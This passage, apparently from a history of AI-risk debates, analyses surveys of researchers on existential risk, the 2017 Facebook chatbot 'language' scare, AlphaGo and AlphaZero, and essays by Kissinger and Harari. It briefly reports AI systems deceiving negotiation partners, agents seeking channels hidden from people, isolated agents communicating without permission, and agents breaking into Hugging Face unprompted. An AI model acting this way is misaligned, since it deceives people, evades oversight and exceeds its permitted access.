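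Both polls appear in the survey Bostrom used for his book. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They thought familiar terms like AGI would bias the answers, so they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist. Then, assuming it would exist at some point, they divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

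| Group | Answers | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI in Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
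| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

About two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and those people were much gloomier than the rest. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their summary that experts saw about a one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, but that figure is an average over all four groups. The most-cited authors gave 21% to those outcomes and 60% to the two good ones. When Muehlhauser cited the survey for the World Economic Forum in December 2014, he used only the most-cited group, which was the fairer choice, although 29 people is a small sample of the field.

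Etzioni thought the survey was a poor basis for alarm and ran his own. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire to 193 of its fellows, who are honoured for major contributions to AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reprints its only question, which quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and then reads, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

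In September MIT Technology Review published the results in Etzioni's article *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, which began with doomsday headlines and traced them largely to Bostrom. Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so counted both the 67.5% and the 25% as people who saw no threat. But the question had not mentioned any threat, so somebody who expected superintelligence in 2050 and was terrified of it would have ticked "more than 25 years".

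Russell, one of the 80, was more or less in this position. He had ticked that box, and he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, wrote a reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom himself expected superintelligence later than most of the experts he had surveyed, so by Etzioni's reasoning Bostrom did not think it was a threat either. They argued that, by the same logic, people should ignore any climate catastrophe more than 25 years away. Müller and Bostrom had actually asked about danger, and more than half of the most-cited authors who answered had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher.

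Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point, but they also overstated their own numbers a little. "More than half" of 29 people may mean only 15. They also suggested that Etzioni could have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", although expecting something is weaker than thinking it inevitable. Etzioni's poll was still relevant to the press coverage he was complaining about. He quoted a Newsweek headline, "Artificial Intelligence Is Coming, and It Could Wipe Us Out", and his results are a reasonable answer to the first half.

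In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He thought everyone now agreed on relying on data, and said of the rest of the dispute that "time will tell". He did not explain how a question about dates could show what people thought about danger.

Other writers repeated his interpretation. BioEdge cited the poll to show what AI experts thought of Bostrom's predictions. *the fearless side of the great debate* (2017), a post on an AI ethics site, cites Etzioni's article to support its claim that most mainstream researchers think "the doomsday concerns are unfounded". The poll's forecast has been accurate so far. No respondent chose the option that superintelligence would arrive within ten years, and that period ended in March 2026 without one.

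### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu and one of the best-known researchers in deep learning, gave the most popular version of the argument from timing. In March 2015 he said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The joke was reasonable advice for a researcher choosing a project that spring, because there was no AGI to test ideas on.

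Russell later offered a different comparison, a project to move the human race to Mars without considering what the settlers would breathe or drink. In his version, somebody is already planning the trip, which was true of AI, given DeepMind's ambitions.

The two comparisons also differ in how much warning people would get. Settlers on Mars would see overpopulation building over generations and have time to respond, but a lack of air would kill them on the first day. Ng's advice to wait makes sense if the dangers of AI grow slowly and visibly, but not if they arrive with the first very capable system. Pinker's confidence in gradual engineering also depends on the dangers growing slowly and visibly, and surveys asking researchers when they expect advanced AI can't test that assumption.

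### The larger surveys

Katja Grace, a researcher who had also signed the 2015 letter, and her colleagues published a better survey in 2017. In 2016 they had written to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them, about 22%, replied. The blog Slate Star Codex welcomed the sample as a fairly good cross-section of the field, unlike Müller and Bostrom's, which drew on "weird futurist conferences". Asked directly about danger, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%.

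Grace repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers and heard from 2,778, or 15%. The team asked how probable it was that future advances in AI would lead to human extinction, or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that reused the question, gives the researchers' median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction.

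Grace invited Dietterich to take part in the survey, but he refused. He objected that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace answered this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She wrote that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, so the extinction questions did not drive many away. Her best evidence is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, a figure that can't have come from worried people rushing to take part. Some respondents may still have written 5% to mean "very unlikely", without a clear reason for choosing it over 0.1%.

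*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a somewhat different pattern, with the experts who knew least about AI safety also the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may seek them out.

The newest large survey seems at first to contradict Grace's. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers, whom they contacted through papers on a site where scientists post their work. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", let people answer in their own words, and sorted the 3,718 replies into categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 3% put existential risk first. In a separate question, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. O'Donovan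 and colleagues consider their result a corrective to the attention existential risk gets from the media and governments.

The 3% figure does correct the impression that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. It cannot show that they think extinction is very improbable, because the question asked them to name their biggest worry. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe some day, but fake videos in every election now, could easily name the videos, and would fit the results of both surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, and some of those respondents may have been thinking of the same problem as Bostrom. Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about dates, and readers can make a similar mistake if they use a question about priorities to judge how likely researchers think extinction is.

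The two teams also disagree about who has the better sample. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%. Both figures are correct, but the higher one counts the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire and the lower one counts the 4,260 whose answers went into the analysis. Either way, more than nine in ten of those invited did not take part, compared with 85% in Grace's 2023 survey, so we can't be very confident that either survey represents the field. O'Donovan and colleagues closed their survey in July 2024, before AI had settled any of the famous open problems in mathematics, and researchers might well answer differently now.

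## The Facebook chatbots said to have invented a language

At the end of July 2017, news sites around the world reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented a language people could not understand. Some added that the engineers had panicked. The chatbots did write odd English, but nobody panicked, and the researchers had dealt with the problem before Facebook announced the project in June. This was the best-known false alarm of the period. It was easy to check because the researchers had published their method, data and code.

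### Books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues wanted to build a program that could bargain in ordinary English. Two negotiators saw the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and had to agree on who got what. Each had a private list of what the items were worth, totalling 10 points. After ten turns either could walk away, and both would then score nothing.

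The researchers first paid people 15 cents a conversation, plus five cents for a perfect score, and collected 5,808 negotiations. A neural network learned to imitate these by predicting, word by word, what a person would say next. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so the researchers added self-play, in which the program practised thousands of negotiations against a copy of itself. After each one, training slightly raised the probability of the words that had led to a good score. The researchers also had the program plan ahead by drafting ten possible messages before each reply, simulating the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sending the message with the best average result.

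In one negotiation, the finished program and a person had these items to divide:

| Item | Number | Value of each to the program | Value of each to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Hat | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ball | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The program offered the person the ball and asked for everything else, which would have given it 10 points and the person 2. The person refused, falsely saying that the ball was no use to them. The program then asked for just the hats, and the person accepted. The person got 6 points, 4 for the books and 2 for the ball. The program still got 10, since the books were worth nothing to it. If the person had held out for one hat, the score would have been 8 to 5 in their favour.

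Lewis and colleagues found many cases like this and wrote that their programs had "learnt to deceive". A more modest description is that asking for worthless items tended to lead to good deals in the simulations.

The full program bargained hard, and only 57% of its conversations with people ended in a deal. People often preferred to get nothing rather than give in to an opponent that kept repeating the same demand. With failed talks counted as zero, the program averaged 4.6 points to their 4.2. The simple imitator reached a deal 76.5% of the time and averaged 4.7 points, slightly more than the full program.

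### Why the English broke down

In some early trials, both programs learned at the same time and were rewarded only for the points they earned from the deal, not for good English. Suppose one program repeats a word and the other treats this as a request for several items. If they reach a good deal, training strengthens the habit, and after thousands of conversations it can replace the English phrase. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave the example of saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of something.

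In the famous excerpt, a program labelled Bob strings together the word "i" and the phrase "everything else", while one labelled Alice repeats that balls have "zero to me to me to me". The meaning of these lines is unclear. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) translates a line like Bob's as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. Quartz suggested that a run of i's might stand for "want" or "orange". Alice's position hardly changes in the excerpt, but a Facebook spokesperson said such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal.

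The linguist Mark Liberman discussed the excerpt in the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*. He accepted the word "language" in the loose sense of "machine language", but thought it unclear whether the system had the sentence structure of a human language. He was willing to bet "a substantial sum" that neither the bots nor their code would be around in ten years.

The researchers made two changes because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. They stopped training one of the two programs once it had learned to imitate people. It had been trained only on the English of the human negotiations, so private code words would have gained its partner little. The other program did one round of imitating people after every four rounds of learning from points. Few of the people who later bargained with this program seemed to realise it was a machine.

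This was a small, harmless version of Wiener's bottle factory. The researchers wanted good deals in readable English but rewarded only the deals. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes that letting AI systems develop their own languages was not dangerous, because such systems are "always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them by people". His answer is more reassuring about his bots than about AI in general, since Wiener and Bostrom were worried about machines that pursue badly stated goals.

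### From a company post to a panic

Facebook announced the research in a post on 14 June 2017. It wrote matter-of-factly that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating", so the phrase came from Facebook rather than the press. The news agency AFP covered the research calmly the same day in *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), which described the agents' feigned interest in worthless items.

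Within two days, Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic had highlighted what she called "a buried line" about the language. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) reported this as possible good news for poetry. On 20 June, LaFrance published the exchange between Bob and Alice in an article that also ran as Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). She noted that some readers of her first piece had found the idea terrifying as well as cool.

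The story reached a larger audience on 14 July, when Co.Design, part of the business magazine Fast Company, asked in a headline whether people should stop AI from inventing languages. The writer, Mark Wilson, had interviewed Batra and Lewis, and he correctly explained why Facebook had gone back to English. Snopes found no fear-mongering in the article, which seems generous given the headline and a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*. After reporting that researchers had noticed the bots using a new language, the passage says, "Then they stopped it." A hurried reader could easily have taken this to mean an emergency shutdown.

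Musk gave his warning to the US governors the next day, and his quarrel with Zuckerberg followed soon after. Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* drew on the Co.Design article. On 28 July EE Journal (2017) ran a notice with the same title and wrote that the system had "prompted concerns we could lose control of AI", though none of the researchers had expressed such a concern.

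The Indian fact-checking site BOOM traced how the story spread from there, in an article republished by Newslaundry as *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017). On 29 July the website Inquisitr used the dialogue from Co.Design in a story that recalled Skynet. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr on 30 July, the Indian news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most of the Indian outlets took the story from IANS. At the end of this chain, Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* reported that Facebook had acted because "things got out of hand".

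The most alarming version was probably BGR's *Facebook Engineers Panic, Pull Plug On AI*, which appeared at about the same time. BGR said that the bots "fully understood each other", that people had no idea what the bots meant, and that Facebook "had no choice but to shut down the system". It suggested that Zuckerberg might become less enthusiastic about AI after "the events of this weekend". The change to the training was at least six weeks old, so no such events had taken place.

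On 31 July The Independent reported that Facebook had shut down two "artificial intelligences", according to Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Facebook’s artificial intelligence robots shut down*. The Sun asked, "Are machines taking over?", and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". According to Gizmodo Australia, a British tabloid quoted a robotics professor who said similar technology "could be lethal" in military robots.

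### The corrections

Batra replied the same day on Facebook, calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He wrote that AI agents inventing their own languages was an established research topic, with publications going back decades. OpenAI had published work of this kind in March. Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He said the team had stopped the experiments in which the English broke down, but that if this counted as shutting down AI, every researcher did it whenever they stopped a job on a computer.

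The word "shut" therefore had some basis. Wilson told BOOM that his understanding was that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots and had probably switched them off briefly to do so. But the fear was invented, and the events were not recent.

Other journalists corrected the story quickly. Gizmodo published McKay's rebuttal, *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (2017), on 31 July, and The Register followed with *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) on 1 August. Some of the corrections contained small mistakes. The Register wrote that the researchers had fixed "a software bug", although the programs had done what the reward encouraged. McKay repeated Co.Design's claim that the system was a "generative adversarial network", which is a different technique. Quartz made the better point that people might worry more about the successful English-speaking bot,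 because it had learned to lie.

The story kept spreading after it was corrected. Sorokopud (2021), in *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic*, found people still sharing it on social media four years later, often with pictures of frightening robots.

### Lipton and the critics of AI journalism

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher who was about to join Carnegie Mellon University, had complained about this sort of coverage a few months before the chatbot story. In *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, a post on his blog Approximately Correct, he argued that the public was very interested in machine learning but knew very little about it, which created an opening for "charlatans". He had seen the incentive himself when he blogged for a data-science site, where articles on deep learning drew about ten times as many readers as others. He accused journalists of failing to tell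 real technology from fictional and of overstating how much neural networks resemble brains. He called Maureen Dowd's Vanity Fair article on Musk a "masterclass in low-quality, opportunistic journalism".

Lipton worried mainly that voters who don't understand the technology can't expect their governments to regulate it sensibly. The chatbot story fits his account well, since it became more exciting and less accurate with each retelling. But he offered little evidence for an "epidemic" beyond his own experience, and one notorious story can't show how alarmist the coverage was in general. He also saw predictions of a singularity, which he called "quasi-religious", as part of the problem. Vague predictions deserve criticism, but making them is a different kind of fault from reporting a panic that never happened.

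During the chatbot scare, Lipton told The Register that the bots were "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles". He put some of the blame on corporate laboratories for "aggressively promoting their breakthroughs" in posts that looked like journalism. Facebook's June post supports him. In it, the company said that the bots can "think intelligently about what to say", and that while people sometimes walk away, the program "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome". A reader would not guess from this that more than four in ten of the program's conversations with people ended without a deal. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt found that some academic papers also had flaws that could mislead the public. In September 2018 Lipton told a conference that it was getting harder to distinguish "what's a real advance and what is snake oil", MIT Technology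 Review reported.

In July 2018 The Guardian published a similar complaint by the writer Oscar Schwartz. According to getAbstract's summary, *The Discourse Is Unhinged*, he warned that the media preferred doomsday scenarios to the field's gradual progress.

Another common complaint was about the use of the *Terminator* films. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) noted the "ominous-looking robots" that illustrated the chatbot stories and the constant references to the films. Facebook's bots had no bodies and could only exchange text about books, hats and balls. The pictures also misrepresent the serious argument for worrying about AI, because Bostrom's paperclip maker could be dangerous without a robot body or any hatred of people. They can as easily persuade sceptics that the whole subject comes from a film as frighten readers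 about a harmless program. Even articles correcting the story referred to the films. The Register's correction included the line "Skynet this ain't", and Snopes ended its fact-check with a Skynet joke.

In early 2026, Batra saw much the same thing happen with Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents could post, and told Kahn that it was like watching the "same movie play out over and over again". Some of the agents appeared to want encrypted channels that people could not read, and Musk announced "the very early stages of the singularity".

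The mechanism was probably different this time. The Facebook bots had drifted from English because they were learning from rewards, whereas the models on Moltbook had finished their training. According to Kahn, they were producing what a bot would be likely to say, based on the science fiction in their training data. Batra pointed out that this data probably also included coverage of his own experiment. The screenshots were also poor evidence. A researcher who checked the three most popular ones found that two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist.

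Kahn still thought future agents might develop private codes if they learned mainly from rewards and had to cooperate. In contrast to both scares, METR found in August 2026 that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another without permission during an evaluation.

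## Henry Kissinger's essay on the end of the Enlightenment

In May 2018, ten months after the stories about Facebook's chatbots, The Atlantic published Henry Kissinger's essay *How the Enlightenment Ends* online, and then in its June issue. Kissinger, who was nearly 95, had been national security adviser and secretary of state to Presidents Nixon and Ford. He was a historian by training and admitted he had no technical competence in AI. Hawking and Musk had warned that people might lose control of AI or be killed by it. Kissinger worried mainly that people might stop understanding the world they lived in, even if the machines did exactly what people wanted.

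### The lecture Kissinger tried to avoid

Kissinger wrote that he had come across AI three years earlier, at a conference on transatlantic issues. He nearly skipped the session on it because it lay outside his usual concerns. In December 2021, he gave a fuller account in the Council on Foreign Relations' Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology. He said he had been trying to leave the AI session when Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, whom he did not know well, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in.

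The conference was almost certainly Bilderberg, a private annual meeting of politicians, executives and academics. TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* dates the lecture to the 2016 meeting, which was in June, according to Fortune's *What to Know About the Bilderberg Group's Secret Annual Meeting* (2016). That date conflicts with Kissinger's memory of hearing about a program that would "soon challenge" the champions of the board game Go, because the program, DeepMind's AlphaGo, had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March.

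The June 2015 Bilderberg meeting in Austria fits better. DW reported that AI was on the agenda, and Digital Journal's *Never mind the G7 or Davos, it's Bilderberg time* names both Kissinger and Schmidt among the guests. The list of participants in Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten includes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who was probably the speaker. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, so Schmidt, the man in the doorway, was chairman of the company that owned the program.

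Kissinger stayed in his seat because the speaker claimed that nobody could have programmed this ability in advance, and that the machine had trained itself through practice. He wondered whether people might meet the same fate as the Incas, who had faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend, and whether such machines would learn to communicate with one another. With Schmidt's help, he then organised private discussions with people from technology and the humanities, which made him more worried.

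### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to control more territory. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that a Go player has about 250 legal moves to choose from and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves in Go and 10¹²³ in chess. No computer can check them all, so a program has to judge which moves are worth considering and who is ahead.

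AlphaGo learned to do this in three stages:

1. Imitation. The researchers trained a neural network on 30 million positions from games that people had played on an internet server. It learned to predict an expert's next move 57% of the time.
2. Self-play. The network then played against earlier versions of itself. A win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. The improved network beat the pure imitator in more than 80% of their games.
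3. Judgement. The researchers trained another network on 30 million positions from the self-play games, so that it could look at a board and estimate who would win.

During a match, AlphaGo used these networks to guide a search. It simulated many continuations, spent most of its effort on promising ones, and played the move it had explored most. The network trained only to imitate human moves guided the search better than the stronger self-play network did. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of good moves, while the self-play network had concentrated on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore relied on what it had learned from human games even during matches, although Kissinger mentions only its practice against itself.

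AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. According to Google, the result surprised even the program's makers. AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of the second game, and Google put the chance of a person playing it at about 1 in 10,000. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a calculator, but this move convinced him that it was creative.

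Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had also given a one-in-10,000 chance of being played. IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion Go Player* reports that the program played badly afterwards because it had given the move such a low probability. Both estimates presumably came from the network that predicted people's moves. If so, AlphaGo's makers could say how unusual move 37 was only because the program had been trained on human games.

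DeepMind then trained a version without the human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes how it began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

AlphaZero, the program that impressed Kissinger most, followed a few weeks later. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied much the same method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). They gave the program only the rules of each game and a score at the end. After four hours of training it played chess better than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. The finished version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the practice games alone, which makes the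 four hours less surprising.

AlphaZero rediscovered the openings that people commonly play, but it had its own style and would give up pieces early for an advantage that appeared only much later. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that the grandmaster Matthew Sadler compared studying its games to "discovering the secret notebooks of some great player from the past". The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy of the network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

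### From the printing press to AI

Kissinger begins his argument with printing in the fifteenth century, which helped people search for empirical knowledge and store it in libraries. Over time, reason replaced religious doctrine as the main way of explaining the world. He thinks today's international order grew out of that Age of Reason, which is why its condition would interest a retired diplomat.

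Next he argues, without citing evidence, that the internet is already weakening the habits that reason depends on. He says people look up facts for immediate use and seldom ask what they mean. Social media surrounds them with other people's opinions, leaving them little of the solitude he thinks people need to form convictions and stick to them. Political leaders have to answer to many small groups with special grievances, which takes away their time to think.

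Kissinger argues that AI goes further than automation, which provides the means to objectives that people have set. AI "establishes its own objectives", he writes, although this is hard to reconcile with his later remark that AI has only one purpose in Go, to win. He also calls AI "inherently unstable" because it keeps changing as it takes in new data. He derives three worries from this.

Kissinger's first concern is that AI may produce results nobody intended. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was meant to make friendly conversation in the style of a 19-year-old girl but soon became racist and sexist. He blames its inability to work out what "friendly" and "reasonable" meant, and asks whether small deviations like this could build up into catastrophic ones. He thinks AI is more likely to misinterpret its instructions in this way than to turn on its creators, as it does in science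 fiction.

This sounds like Wiener and Bostrom, but their machines go wrong for different reasons. Wiener's bottle factory follows its instructions exactly, and Bostrom's paperclip maker understands what its owner meant but carries on anyway. Kissinger's machine lacks context and so fails to understand. If that is the main danger, AI should become safer as it gets better at understanding people. If Bostrom is right, understanding will not be enough, because the machine also has to care about what people meant.

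Kissinger's second worry is that AI may change how people think and what they value, even when it does what they ask. He says people played Go both to win and to learn strategies that might be useful elsewhere in life. AlphaGo played only to win, and he thinks it has changed the nature of the game for everyone. He then turns to machines that answer questions about the meaning of life, and asks, "Do we want children to learn values through discourse with untethered algorithms?" The question was far-sighted in 2018, when Facebook's negotiating bots could discuss only books, hats and balls.

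The third worry, and the one closest to the essay's title, is that AI may reach the right answer without being able to explain it. Kissinger imagines a driverless car that has to choose between killing a grandparent and killing a child. If asked why it chose as it did, the car might truthfully answer that its makers had trained it to act, not to explain. In Go, a missing explanation does little harm because the result of the game shows whether the strategy worked. A government that took an AI's advice in a crisis would need the reasons more, because it would find it much harder to tell whether different advice would have been better.

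Kissinger concludes that the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas that a new technology then spread, whereas AI is a technology "in search of a guiding philosophy". He does not expect anyone to supply that philosophy unprompted. In his view, engineers want to push the limits of what is possible, companies see huge profits, and philosophers either know too little about how AI works or are overawed by it. He asks AI developers to consider his questions in their engineering, and suggests that the US government set up a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to develop a national vision. He does not propose a ban, a pause or any particular regulation.

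### What would end

Kissinger uses "the Enlightenment" to mean an age in which people expected human reason to explain the world. He lists how civilisations have explained things to themselves: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the nineteenth century and ideology in the twentieth. On that list the Enlightenment ended about two hundred years ago, but people devised all four kinds of explanation and could argue about them in terms they understood. He fears that the whole series will end if machines reach correct conclusions by routes that nobody can follow. He does not predict human extinction or the end of science.

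The title is also more definite than the essay, in which Kissinger never says that the Enlightenment is ending. He asks what will become of human consciousness if AI surpasses its power to explain things. The concern he calls most ominous is that AI will gradually diminish "human competence and the human condition itself" by mastering skills much faster than people do.

Kissinger and Schmidt discussed an example at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2021. Researchers at MIT had used AI to search about 100 million compounds for a new kind of antibiotic. Schmidt said that one network proposed candidates and another graded them by how much they differed from existing antibiotics. This produced a drug called halicin, which appeared to work very well. Kissinger interrupted to say that the researchers knew that it worked but not why, and that this was different from Enlightenment thinking. The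 example illustrates his point more clearly than AlphaZero does, because a drug matters even to people who have no interest in board games. It also shows why few people would want to give up such discoveries just because nobody could explain them.

### Harari's fear of obedient machines

That October, The Atlantic published another humanist's warning, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018). Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian who writes popular books about the human past and future, adapted the article from his *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. He was also impressed by AlphaZero's four hours of training, but he drew a political conclusion from it.

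Harari starts with jobs. Earlier machines competed with people mainly in manual skills, and people moved to work that needed thinking. AI competes in thinking too, and he knows of no third kind of skill in which people will always be ahead. In chess, teams of people and computers used to beat computers playing alone, but by 2018 the human partners had little to contribute. He suggests that by 2050 there might be a "useless class" whose members have lost their economic value and may then lose their political power.

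In his main argument, he treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates them in one place. With twentieth-century technology, no central office could handle so much information, which is one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. Machine learning could turn this concentration from the great weakness of dictatorships into their great advantage, because it improves with more data. A government that ignores privacy and puts a billion people's records into a single database may get better results than one that leaves the records scattered.

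Harari's examples are more concrete than Kissinger's. He recounts how a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer in October 2017, with the words "Good morning!" Facebook's software mistranslated the greeting as "Hurt them". Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him when they discovered the error. Harari also imagines a North Korea in which everyone wears a bracelet that detects anger when the wearer looks at a picture of the leader.

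Kissinger and Harari feared nearly opposite things. Kissinger worried about machines whose reasoning people cannot follow, while Harari wrote that people should fear AI "because it will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". Their views were closest on how people come to rely on machines. Harari expected people to hand over more and more decisions because the machines' advice usually works, and he pictured Anna Karenina asking Siri whether to leave her husband. Kissinger likewise warned against "merely accepting the results" of a mathematical process as if it were thought.

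Harari's remedies were to regulate who owns data and to spend as much on understanding the human mind as on improving AI. The weakest part of his case is the assumption that whoever has the most data wins. AlphaZero learned chess without human data, using only the rules and a lot of computing power. Schmidt, who worried about China as much as anyone, conceded in 2021 that researchers might get better at working with the amounts of data available in America, which would reduce China's advantage. Harari's confidence that machines will obey also looks less justified since 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. His worry about surveillance does not depend on either assumption, since the labourer's arrest required only an ordinary translation program and a police force that trusted it.

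### The Mattis memo and the National Security Commission

Kissinger's essay reached the White House within weeks. The New York Times revealed in August 2018, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Now a Pentagon Priority. Will Silicon Valley Help?*, that the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, had sent President Trump a four-paragraph memo in May asking for a national strategy on AI. Mattis argued that the United States was not keeping up with China, quoted Kissinger's essay and enclosed a copy.

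Mattis, the head of the Pentagon, also asked for a presidential commission, as Kissinger had. He wanted it to help the country compete with China and lead in both defence and the "transformation of the human condition". The phrase comes from a sentence in which Kissinger complains that governments would sooner study AI's uses for security and intelligence than explore that transformation.

This much of the essay's influence is well documented. A cabinet member read it, took a phrase and probably a proposal from it, and passed it to the president. It is much harder to show that the essay changed policy, because policy was already moving:

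| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | China publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| December 2017 | The White House's National Security Strategy singles out AI as critical to growth and security |
| 10 May 2018 | The White House announces a committee to advise it on AI research |
| By 16 May 2018 | Kissinger's essay is online |
| Later in May 2018 | Mattis sends his memo |
| June 2018 | The Pentagon sets up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
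| February 2019 | Trump signs an executive order on AI, and the Pentagon publishes its own AI strategy |

C4ISRNET's *Alexa, how does the US lead in military AI?* (2018) already described AI as an official national priority that January. MeriTalk dates the memo to shortly after the White House committee was announced, and VentureBeat to some weeks after the administration formed its advisory council. The blog post *16 May 2018* (2018) quotes the essay, so Mattis could have read the essay before the end of May.

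The executive order of February 2019 was roughly what Mattis had requested. But Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) describes a Pentagon preoccupied with a "destabilizing" Chinese threat, and officials had been worrying about China before Kissinger's essay appeared. They would very likely have produced a similar strategy without him.

Kissinger's known connection to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence is its chairman, Schmidt, who had introduced him to the subject. Kissinger had called for a commission, but he and Mattis wanted a presidential one. Congress created this one, in a defence act that Trump signed on 13 August 2018, about two weeks before the Times revealed the memo. It also lacked the purpose that Kissinger had put "above all", which was to relate AI to humanistic traditions. Kissinger spoke at the commission's conference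 in November 2019, according to a photo caption in TIME. The commission produced a 756-page report, and Schmidt said in December 2021 that Congress had put about half of its recommendations into that year's defence legislation.

Kissinger interested people who ran foreign and defence policy in AI's effects, and they were more likely to read a former secretary of state than a computer scientist. His friend Schmidt later gave him too much credit, saying at the Nixon Library in March 2025 that until Kissinger came along, "none of us were talking about" AI's effects on governance, society and identity (quoted in the Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025)). Horvitz had started a hundred-year study of such effects in 2014, and thousands of people had signed the open letter of 2015.

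### From philosophy to arms control

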